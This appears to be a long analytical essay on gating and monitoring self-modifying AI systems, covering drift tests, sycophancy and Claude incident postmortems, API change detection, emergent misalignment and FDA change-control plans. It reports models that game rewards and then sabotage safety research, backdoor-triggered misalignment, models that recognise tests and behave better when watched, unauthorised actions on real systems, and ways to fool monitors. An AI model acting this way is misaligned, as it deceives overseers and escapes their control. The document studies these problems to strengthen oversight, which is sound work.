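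In a companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), Scrivens tested eighteen classifiers on changes to a small neural network that steered a simulated robot around obstacles. The classifiers judged each change from the network's weights, or summaries of them, without running the network. None met both conditions. One passed 37% of harmful changes and 42% of safe ones, while another rejected everything after step 42. In three other robot simulations, the separation was below 0.1, so the gates did little better than guessing. When Scrivens let three other gates run full simulations, two made no misses, but they needed much more computation. The experiments show how hard it is to judge a network from its weights, but they are much weaker evidence about gates that test behaviour.

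### Accepting only changes close to a safe version

Scrivens avoids this problem with a gate that accepts a modification only if it can prove the modification is safe. The gate starts from a version known to be safe with some margin *m*, such as the robot's smallest distance from any obstacle. It also needs an upper bound *K* on how far the robot's path can shift per unit of change in the weights. Any modification smaller than *m*/*K* is too small to cause a collision, so the gate only has to measure the size of the change, and its miss rate is zero.

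For the robot, a margin of 0.326 and a *K* of 44.6 gave a radius of 0.0073. The gate accepted all 500 changes, but they were only about a thirtieth of the size of those in the classifier tests. At that larger size, the gate would have accepted fewer than one in a million.

To improve further, the system has to move to a new version, check its safety again and draw a new radius around it. Over ten such moves, the robot's score rose by about 10%, but the margin shrank from 0.357 to 0.050. When Scrivens repeated the method with a robot arm among obstacles, one run in five let through six unsafe changes in 400 checks, which a valid value of *K* would have prevented.

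Scrivens also tested the method on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, by changing 147,456 weights added to it. A changed model counted as "safe" if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its value after fine-tuning. All 50 random changes inside the radius met this standard, as did 92 of 100 outside it. So the check can run on a language model, but a model that predicts text well can still give harmful advice. *K* was also estimated from samples, then multiplied by five for safety, and 50 successes can't rule out that 5% of changes inside the radius are unsafe.

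The definition of "safe" mattered even more with Qwen2.5-7B, a larger language model. Staying close to an approved version does not protect against unsafe behaviour if the approval was wrong. Scrivens checked the model's responses to ten hostile prompts whenever training moved outside the radius, and the model passed all 42 checks. In a second run with 50 prompts, it failed 20 of 49 checks and was still unsafe at the end.

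The impossibility result doesn't apply if designers allow only modifications of a kind where safe and harmful ones never look alike. It also assumes continuous changes, such as small adjustments to weights, so it doesn't directly cover edits to a harness's code. The main proof assumes that the distribution of proposed modifications stays the same, but a self-improving system will probably change what it proposes. If it learns which modifications pass, harmful ones may come to resemble safe ones more closely.

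### Drift below the limit

A gate that compares each version only with the one before can allow a large total change, even if it applies its rule without error. Suppose an agent refuses 95% of harmful requests in a test, and a rule stops it whenever a modification changes that figure by more than 2 points. If each modification lowers the figure by half a point, the rule never stops the agent, and after 100 modifications it refuses only 45% of the requests.

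When a limit is a ratio, the total change it permits grows even faster. The Infinity Machine's gate lets each new version cost up to 1.5 times as much as the current one, so ten modifications could make the system 58 times as expensive. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calculates that a 1% loss of safety compliance per generation becomes a 40% loss after 50 generations. The calculation is an illustration, not a measurement, and it assumes every generation changes in the same direction.

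Medical statisticians call gradual decline through successive approvals "bio-creep". *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated it for software updates. Bio-creep occurred regularly under policies that put no guaranteed limit on errors. Two policies with guaranteed limits controlled it without blocking many useful updates. According to a follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), that protection holds only if the data come from the same distribution throughout.

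### Two ways to detect drift

One fix is to compare every version with the same early version, called the *reference version*. In the example, the agent has lost 2.5 points by the fifth modification, so a limit of 2 points stops it there.

Another is a cumulative-sum test, which keeps a running total of recent losses. If *x*ₜ is the loss at step *t*, the total is

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *k*)

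where *k* is an allowance for harmless variation. With an allowance of 0.25 and a limit of 4, each half-point loss adds 0.25 to the total. It reaches 4 at the sixteenth step, when the agent has lost 8 points.

| Loss at each step | Previous version, limit 2 | Reference version, limit 2 | Cumulative sum, allowance 0.25, limit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points | Never fires | Step 11 | Never fires |
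| 0.5 points | Never fires | Step 5 | Step 16 |
| 1 point | Never fires | Step 3 | Step 6 |
| 3 points | Step 1 | Step 1 | Step 2 |

The cumulative sum never detects a steady loss smaller than its allowance, because it limits how fast behaviour changes, not how far. But when behaviour improves before it declines, the cumulative sum detects the decline sooner than a comparison with a reference version does. If the refusal rate rises from 90% to 100% and then falls by half a point per step, comparison with a reference version at 90% triggers a stop only after 25 steps of decline, while the cumulative sum still triggers one after 16.

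Both methods depend on precise measurement. If an agent refuses about 90% of 1,000 independent test requests, random error is about one percentage point, so a half-point fall after one modification is too small to detect, but twenty such falls add up to a clear 10-point drop. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) first measures how much results vary when the model hasn't changed. It then tests how much real change its method can detect, using models trained on medical advice with varying shares of subtly harmful answers. The drift was concentrated in a few aspects of behaviour, so a single overall score would have missed it.

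Drift rules are harder to use when much of the change is wanted. A limit on total change from the reference version will keep stopping an agent that is supposed to improve. If engineers make the current version the new reference after each stop, the agent in the example can still lose 50 points over 20 approved resets. With a cumulative sum, they would have to raise the allowance to match the wanted rate of change, and unwanted drift at the same rate would then not trigger a review.

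Engineers can avoid part of this problem by applying the rule only to behaviour that should stay the same. For example, they might let an agent's coding score rise freely but compare its refusals with those of the reference version. *ReSI* (Pu et al., 2026) describes a system that repeatedly updates a model to make it safer, and requires each new version to meet standards for following instructions and answering harmless requests that are set relative to the initial model. The four models tested went through only one to three accepted rounds, too few to show whether these standards prevent drift over a long series.

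The test has to stay fixed as well. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026), another survey, warns that an evaluator revised using outputs it previously selected may reinforce its own blind spots. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment in which an evaluator changed alongside the skills it judged. After the researchers removed the evaluator's fixed points of comparison, one of its measures passed almost everything.

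### Drift in experiments

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) measured safety after agents had changed their weights, memory, tools or workflow. In one experiment, two models with seven billion weights each set themselves coding problems and trained on the results for 200 steps. The researchers tested the models' responses to harmful requests every ten steps and found that safety declined gradually. A reference version is most useful for detecting this kind of gradual decline.

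Memory alone can have a similar effect. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds solving software problems and writing down useful strategies, while its weights stayed the same. With these notes, its refusal rate for requests to write harmful code fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. Since the rate fell by 45 points over three rounds, it must have fallen by at least 15 points in one of them. Running the safety test after each round would therefore have revealed the decline, even if each version had been compared only with the previous one.

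In another experiment, a simulated customer-service agent ran for 100 rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds lead to good ratings. A drift test gives no early warning of such a change because no gradual change precedes it.

Shao and colleagues also let a program optimise an agent's workflow for coding over 20 rounds. The refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, an average of about 1.5 points per round. They tested safety only before and after, so it is unclear whether a 2-point limit per round would have triggered a review. The final workflow made three attempts at each task and combined them. This looked harmless, but the combining step tended to choose the more detailed answer even when it was more dangerous.

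The repairs recovered only part of the loss. Telling the coding agent to treat its notes as references and make its own decisions raised refusals from 54.4% to 66.9%. Adding a safety instruction to the workflow raised refusals from 5.6% to 13.1%.

Training material can also cause drift even when every example looks safe. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, had models answer 20 harmful prompts with an extra cue attached, such as the word "Excellent". They trained each model to give the same answers without the cue, then repeated the process with the updated model. At first, the models refused or safely answered every prompt. Yet on a separate set of 440 unsafe requests, Qwen3 14B's compliance rose from 31% to 97%, and Phi-4 14B's from 26% to 94%. Scores on mathematics and instruction-following tests held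 up, so a gate that checked only ability would have passed these models.

The cue "Do not help with my request" produced no such increase, and neither did randomly chosen harmless prompts with an ordinary cue. But the researchers could select harmless prompts that raised Qwen3's compliance to 83%. They suspect that the cue slightly shifts the first few words of an answer and that repeated training amplifies the shift. Their measurements fit this explanation, since the models moved steadily further from their initial versions, mostly in those first words. The headline figures come from the most harmful stage of training at which the models still wrote coherently, so they show how far the drift can go rather than where it would typically end.

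In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) tried to control drift during self-improvement. Their system combines changes in meaning, vocabulary, structure and the overall distribution of outputs into one index, and stops when the index exceeds 0.44. A constraint-preserving loss penalises breaches of set rules, such as the rule against inventing facts. They ran Qwen3-8B on 189 tasks for up to 20 cycles each. Quality rose by 18.3% in coding, 16.8% in mathematics and 3.8% in truthfulness. The index averaged between 0.32 and 0.35, but tended to rise during 68 of the tasks. The truthfulness tasks produced 170 rule violations, more than half of them fabrications.

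This is weak evidence that the method prevents drift. The system stops a task when the index passes 0.44, which helps keep the average below that level. The index also counts changes in wording and structure that may be improvements. Each task had its own series of cycles, so the experiment did not follow one system through a long series of lasting modifications. The paper also gives conflicting figures, 27.5% and 91.5%, for the share of tasks that settled within the limit.

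In all these experiments, the procedure for making changes stayed the same. Pu and colleagues say it is an open question whether behavioural rules survive when a system also revises that procedure and uses the revised version for many further updates.

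## Whether tests of an updated model show how it behaves in use

The experiments on drift were short, and nearly all took place in a laboratory. There is a much larger record of people updating models that millions of others already use. In that setting, the scheme's gate corresponds roughly to tests before release, its monitors to staff who follow usage figures and complaints, and its stop to a rollback to the previous version. OpenAI and Anthropic have published detailed accounts of three episodes in which this arrangement failed. Each time, the tests before release found nothing that the company treated as a reason to hold back the update.

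### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why testing before release did not stop the update.

The update combined several changes, meant partly to make better use of feedback, memory and recent information. OpenAI tests many such changes separately before combining them, and each of these had looked beneficial. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A reward signal is a score that training uses to make some responses more likely than others. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery. If so, a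 gate that examined each change separately could have worked as intended and still missed the fault.

Automated tests of the combined model, including tests of behaviour, generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users, people seemed to like the new version. The only warning came from some expert testers who, after spending time talking to the model, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were concerned about its tone and style and did not specifically flag sycophancy.

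No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour discourage it and the company had discussed the risk for some time. The company had to weigh good test results against a few subjective impressions, and it launched the update.

The A/B result was weaker evidence than it looked, because these tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses, and OpenAI had trained the update partly on the same kind of feedback. A model trained to win approval will tend to score well on a measure of approval, regardless of how else it has changed.

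The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) records the public reaction. By Sunday 27 April, two days after the rollout finished, OpenAI had concluded from feedback and usage data that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. The full rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours, even though the old version was ready to use.

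Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems such as deception, hallucination and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It had previously used its tests for deception and hallucination more to track progress. It also committed to blocking launches based on testers' impressions, even when A/B results look good, and planned an early trial with volunteers. The commitment gives testers' warnings more weight, but OpenAI did not specify how many warnings would block a launch or whose warnings would count.

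### Three faults in Claude in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes faults in the software and machines that run Claude. These faults gave many users worse answers, even though the model's weights had not changed.

The first fault began on 5 August, when 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread the load between servers misrouted many more requests, and the misrouted share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted. Some had far more, because once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too.

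On 25 August, a faulty setting began to insert unlikely tokens (words or pieces of words), so a Thai greeting might appear in the middle of an English answer. A third fault came from an attempted repair. In December 2024, engineers had found that the software sometimes dropped the most probable next token, and had added a workaround. In August they fixed what they thought was the underlying cause and removed the workaround, but it had been hiding a deeper fault in the same part of the system. The new code was an improvement in itself, but it failed because something else had come to depend on the code it replaced. An agent that tidies up its own program runs the same risk.

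Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety tests and released changes to small groups first. The tests missed the damage partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the mistake may barely affect a benchmark score based only on the final answer. The misrouting also arose in the live system, so a test on a correctly configured server would not have revealed it.

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first tell their reports from the usual variation in feedback. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with the load-balancing change. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong, so a monitor may have good reasons for not seeing the evidence.

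Anthropic has since added a check for unexpected characters, developed tests that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, and said it would run quality tests continuously on the live system. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on its status page, marks the incident as resolved on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault appeared.

### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

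A later episode is closer to self-improvement, because engineers changed only the harness, which a self-modifying coding agent might also do. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces a month of complaints to three changes.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium because long pauses were making the program appear frozen. In its tests, the medium setting had produced slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. Those results may well have been right, but users disagreed with the trade-off, and most never changed the setting. The company restored the higher default on 7 April.

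On 26 March, Anthropic released a change meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the deletion repeat at every turn for the rest of the session, so Claude kept working with less and less memory of why it had made its earlier choices. The change had passed several human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments inside the company had made the bug hard to reproduce there, and finding the cause took more than a week.

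People could read this harness edit, but those who did missed the fault. Anthropic later gave the same code to its automated reviewer. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code, and Opus 4.6 did not. That is encouraging about newer reviewers, though checking a change already known to be faulty is easier than reviewing hundreds of ordinary changes.

The third change, on 16 April, added an instruction for Claude to keep text between its actions to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless the task needed more. Several weeks of tests had shown no loss in performance. During the investigation, engineers removed lines of the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. They withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

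A small drop in performance is hard to detect. Suppose a model normally passes 70% of tasks and an update lowers this to 67%. If the results are independent, a test needs about 3,700 tasks per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. A test with 500 tasks per version would detect it less than a fifth of the time. Giving both versions the same tasks helps because it removes some of the random variation.

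Fortune (2026) reported that some users had cancelled their subscriptions, and that an AI executive at the chip company AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Others felt that Anthropic had dismissed their complaints. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of tests for every change to the system prompt, have more staff use the public version, and gradually release any change that might reduce intelligence.

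### What caught the problems

| Change | Began | Reversed or fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o | 24 April 2025 | 29 April | 5 |
| Misrouted requests | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| Stray characters | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Dropped tokens | 25 August 2025 | 4 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) | 10 to 18 |
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
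| Deleted reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| Word limits | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

Neither company describes a numerical limit that stopped any of these changes automatically. Complaints played a part in all three episodes, and people then had to decide whether they indicated a real problem. The median time to a reversal or first fix was ten days. At the rate of the Darwin Gödel Machine's main experiment, a self-modifying agent would have produced about 60 new versions in ten days, many of them descended from the faulty one.

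A rule that triggers a review when the complaint rate passes a set limit might have shortened some of these delays. Suppose 1% of requests normally lead to a complaint, and 10% of misrouted requests do. When the fault affected 0.8% of requests, the overall complaint rate would have risen only to 1.07%, which ordinary variation could hide. When it affected 16%, the rate would have reached 2.44%, and a limit of twice the normal rate would have triggered a review within hours. Such a rule catches faults that annoy users, but it would be much less effective at catching sycophancy, since many users of the sycophantic GPT-4o gave it a thumbs-up.

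In the GPT-4o case, people noticed something before release, but there was no agreed way to weigh their impressions against the figures. Even when a published test result warns of a behaviour, the behaviour can still occur. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses incidents in which Claude models, being tested without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, gained access to real computer systems or took unauthorised actions on the internet. The company blames poor operational security and two tendencies in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Testing had already revealed both tendencies, and the company had described them in earlier system cards, the reports that companies publish about the testing of new models.

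### Detecting a change from outside

Customers can also monitor a model without the company's help. The simplest method is to send the same questions at intervals and compare the answers. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou did this with the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and found, among other changes, that the share of the programs it wrote that ran exactly as written fell from 52% to 10%.

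Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 had become worse. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the study had found changed behaviour, not lost ability. The June version often put formatting marks around its code, which stopped the text from running directly, but the code inside might have been just as good. The objection is right about ability, but the new marks were still a fault for a business whose software ran GPT-4's output automatically, and a behavioural rule is supposed to detect that kind of change.

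Comparing scores also discards information, because two versions can get the same number of questions right while giving quite different answers. Statistical tests can instead check whether two sets of answers plausibly came from the same distribution. *You've Changed* (2025) applies such a test to measurable features of the text. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compared the answers themselves, using a measure of text similarity. With about ten samples per prompt, their test detected the median type of alteration 77.4% of the time. They also checked 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 gave a different distribution of answers from the weights Meta had released.

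Such tests are expensive to repeat every hour. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, made them much cheaper by using the probabilities behind a model's choice of words. Their prompt is the single letter "x", and they request one token in reply. Some services also return the logarithms of the probabilities of the likeliest tokens. The numbers fluctuate even when the model is unchanged, so the method averages several readings from each period and computes

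*S* = (1/*n*) Σ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|

where *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the average log probabilities of token *i* in the earlier and later periods, and *n* is the number of tokens. To judge whether *S* is large, the method shuffles all the readings into two random groups, recomputes *S*, and repeats this many times. If hardly any shuffle gives a value as large as the real one, the model has probably changed.

This works because most training alters nearly all of a model's weights, which affects its reply even when the prompt is a single irrelevant letter. The method could often detect one step of further training. Given one changed and one unchanged model, it gave the changed one the higher score about 91.5% of the time. Hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for the test by Gao and colleagues.

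Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 services for more than four months. Their alarm went off only when *S* was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This happened 37 times, on 29 services, and 34 of the alarms were for models with public weights, which users might expect to stay the same. When the researchers asked companies about earlier suspected changes, none would give details, so nobody outside the companies knows how many alarms were false.

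Only 23% of the services that responded in one survey returned these probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, therefore designed a test that needs only the words. It uses prompts for which two first words are almost exactly tied. A model gives each possible word a score *z*, and a setting called the temperature, *T*, controls how strongly it favours the highest. If two scores differ by *δ*, the odds between the words are

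exp(*δ*/*T*) to 1

If an update separates the scores of two tied words by 0.05, the odds between them at a temperature of 1 become 1.05 to 1, a change nobody would notice. At a temperature of 0.01, the odds become about 148 to 1, so a model that used to choose each word about half the time now almost always chooses the same one.

When a prompt has two equally likely one-word replies, three replies to it will be identical a quarter of the time, so one prompt is not enough. With five independent prompts, the chance that this happens on all of them is about one in 1,000. The test used five prompts, with three new replies to each, and ranked a changed model above an unchanged one about 90% of the time. Hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. In a trial on 53 services over 23 days, the test identified lasting changes in eight. One of these matched a public notice that Together AI had begun sending requests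 for one Mistral model to a different model.

These methods are very sensitive but reveal almost nothing about what changed. They would probably have detected the GPT-4o update, which OpenAI did not proactively announce, but not that the updated model flattered people. If an agent retrains itself every night, they would raise an alarm after every update. They are more useful when the model should not be changing, such as when a company has frozen an agent for review. An alarm would then suggest that the running model is no longer the approved one. A provider could defeat the check by recognising the test prompts and answering only those consistently, although Chauvin and colleagues point out that this might create inconsistencies elsewhere.

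### Damage outside the area that changed

Testing only the skill that an update targets can miss harmful changes in the model's other behaviour. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered requests for code with insecure programs and didn't mention the flaws. The examples contained nothing about violence, politics or the role of AI. Afterwards, the model sometimes said that AI should enslave people, and it gave dangerous advice to someone who was bored. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, while the original model gave no misaligned answers.

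Training on the same programs did not have this effect when the researchers changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a security class. This suggests that the apparent intention behind the code mattered. The model trained with the original requests may have learned to act like someone who would secretly harm a user, and then acted that way in other situations.

A test of whether the new model's code worked could have missed all this. So could a standard test of refusals, because the model still refused most openly harmful requests. In another version of the experiment, the assistant in the training examples wrote insecure code only when the request contained a particular phrase. The resulting model gave misaligned answers to other questions when they contained the phrase and almost none otherwise, so testers who didn't know the phrase would have had little chance of finding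 the problem.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced emergent misalignment by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about sport. It appeared in models with as few as half a billion weights, and in some cases about 40% of answers were misaligned. The training sets were deliberately bad, so these figures do not measure how often ordinary updates cause misalignment.

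MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) came closer to ordinary conditions in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks that Anthropic had used for real models. When it learned to cheat, it also became more willing to sabotage safety research and cooperate with malicious users. Safety training based on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversational tests, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. Even a broad test can therefore mislead if its format differs from the way people use the system.

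Removing an ability raises a similar difficulty. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of erasing it. A low test score would then show only that the usual questions no longer brought out the knowledge.

Tests under a rule on self-modification should therefore cover behaviour that the update was not meant to change, in the settings where people will use the agent. They cannot cover everything, and a designer who knows the purpose of an update is likely to test the wrong things first.

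### Models that recognise a test

All these tests assume that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. That assumption has become harder to defend. Anthropic reported in its September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model sometimes said it thought it was being tested. When researchers weakened the internal signals associated with this recognition, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, notes that a simple method of adjusting internal activity worked better in this research than complex ones.

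A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so counting the times it says it is being tested gives only a minimum for how often it recognises one. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found cases of such unstated recognition during Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6.

If a model can recognise tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour could be much lower than its rate in use. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it thinks it is in a test, and misbehaves 10% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 80% of test situations, testers will measure a rate of 2%. If it mistakes 5% of real situations for tests, the rate in use will be 9.5%. Running more tests of the same kind would make the 2% estimate more precise but no closer to 9.5%.

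A good result is harder to interpret if the model recognised the test, although recognition doesn't prove that the model is trying to deceive anyone, and it may behave equally well after recognising a test. Recognition also makes it harder to check the hyperproperty that an agent "would act the same if unobserved", because a comparison of watched and unwatched runs fails if the model recognises both as tests.

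Comparing versions can mislead in the same way. If an update makes a model better at recognising tests, its measured misbehaviour may fall while its behaviour in use stays the same or gets worse, and a gate would record this as an improvement.

### Reading internal activity

One reply is that monitors can look inside the model instead of relying on its outward behaviour. As a model works, each layer produces long lists of numbers called *activations*, which researchers can search for signs of what the model has recognised or is about to do. The content tripwires that Bostrom described in 2014 depended on a similar kind of inspection.

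The simplest tool is a *probe*, a small program trained to detect a particular pattern in the activations. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when models exploit faults in how a task is scored, and describes probes that detect this behaviour as it happens. Goodfire sells tools for inspecting models, so it has an interest in the result. Such a probe could help detect when a self-improving agent games its own evaluation, provided the signal also appears when the agent finds a new way to cheat.

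Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' method doesn't require anyone to specify the pattern in advance. One copy of the model turns an activation into a short written description, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the original numbers from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, which encourages the first copy to make its descriptions informative. The descriptions became more informative during training, and agents that used them did better at finding out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. But the training doesn't directly require descriptions to be true or understandable, and the researchers checked their main findings with other methods.

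Shone and Dunlap used a model's individual neurons, which need no extra training, to detect harmful text. In models with public weights, the neurons they selected generally did this better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Comparing each neuron before and after further training also helped an auditor find hidden behaviour, including emergent misalignment. This comparison is a promising check for a gate because it starts from what changed inside the model, so the tester doesn't have to guess which questions would reveal a problem.

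Monitors of this type are becoming more important as outward evidence gets less informative. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, likewise reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

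Anthropic has built tools that translate internal activity into text, and it already uses them as a basis for monitors on its working systems. Lindsey, giving the company's own assessment, judges that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

Self-modification makes the reliability problem worse, because a monitor built for one version has to interpret the activations of the next. Shone and Dunlap found that further training tends to reuse neurons' existing functions, so a monitor may still work after a small update. A successor trained from scratch would have different neurons, and engineers would have to rebuild the monitor and test it on known cases before they could draw any conclusion from the absence of an alert.

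## Medical software: changes approved in advance and changes that need review

OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves which test results would hold back an update to ChatGPT or Claude. A company that sells medical software in the United States can agree on these criteria with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it changes the software. The FDA normally requires a new application when a maker significantly changes an authorised device. A maker that retrains its model every few months would therefore have to file one application after another.

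A *predetermined change control plan* avoids this. The maker lists the changes it intends to make and the tests each must pass, and the FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The maker can then release any listed change that passes its tests. Any other change is still subject to the ordinary rules.

### The law and the three parts of a plan

The legal basis is section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022. It covers all medical devices, not just software, and removes the need for a new application when a change is consistent with an approved plan. The FDA's presenters stressed in a webinar, *Final Guidance* (2025), that plans are optional.

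The FDA explains what it expects for AI in non-binding guidance. The current version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from 18 August 2025, according to the National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025). It recommends the same three parts as the FDA's December 2024 version, which describes them as follows:

- The *description of modifications* lists each planned change and the performance it should achieve. The FDA wants a limited number of specific, testable changes, such as retraining on more data of the same kind or accepting images from another make of scanner. None may alter the device's intended use.
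- The *modification protocol* sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and install the update. It includes pass marks fixed in advance.
- The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and what they do together. OpenAI's sycophantic update shows why the last of these matters, since its parts had looked beneficial when tested separately.

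A change can go ahead without a new application if it is on the list and the maker has followed the protocol and met its pass marks. If a change fails its tests and the maker can't resolve the problem, they should record the failure and leave the change out. Departing from the plan generally makes it illegal to sell the device, and the FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new review. The guidance makes no exception for changes that make the plan stricter, whereas Soni's system could tighten its own limits without approval.

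One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. The maker's plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, as long as the software still detects nearly as many real emergencies as the original. In one scenario, the retrained model meets this standard and the maker releases it. In another, the retrained model can also predict instability before it starts. The maker wants to advertise this ability but has to apply again, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

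In that example the maker noticed the new ability and wanted to sell it. A plan offers much less protection against an ability that nobody notices, because its tests measure only the performance people thought to list.

### Fibresolve's second version

Fibresolve, made by the American company Imvaria, analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. More than 200 other lung diseases can resemble it, and telling them apart sometimes takes surgery. The FDA authorised Fibresolve in 2024, together with a plan for changing it. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), which Imvaria staff co-wrote, describes an update made under that plan.

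Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds another model that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (how much air a person can breathe out after a full breath), and combines the two models' results. If the extra information is missing, the software uses version 1 alone, as it did for 29 of the 300 patients in the test.

The plan sets limits on *sensitivity*, the share of patients with the disease whom the software identifies, and *specificity*, the share of patients without it whom the software correctly rules out. It also limits how much worse the new version may be than the old one.

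| Measure | Limit | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Above 30% | 41.0% | 44.6% |
| Specificity | Above 80% | 86.6% | 88.0% |
| Change in sensitivity | No worse than −10 points | | +3.6 points |
| Change in specificity | No worse than −10 points | | +1.4 points |

Of the 83 patients with the disease, version 2 identified 37 and version 1 identified 34. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the plan required only that the update not be much worse.

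To meet the 30% limit, the update has to score well above 30% in the test, because the results must show that its sensitivity isn't above the limit just by luck. With 83 patients and the usual 5% risk of error, that takes 33 correct identifications, or 40%. The update could have identified one patient fewer than version 1 and still passed, but not two fewer. With ten times as many patients, about 33% would have been enough. A limit on performance therefore means little unless the plan also fixes the number of patients in the test.

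A fixed limit also helps against drift. Even if each update loses only a little sensitivity, one with a sensitivity below 30% would rarely pass, and only by chance in sampling. The FDA recommends comparing each update with both the original device, as a reference, and the latest version, to check for sudden change.

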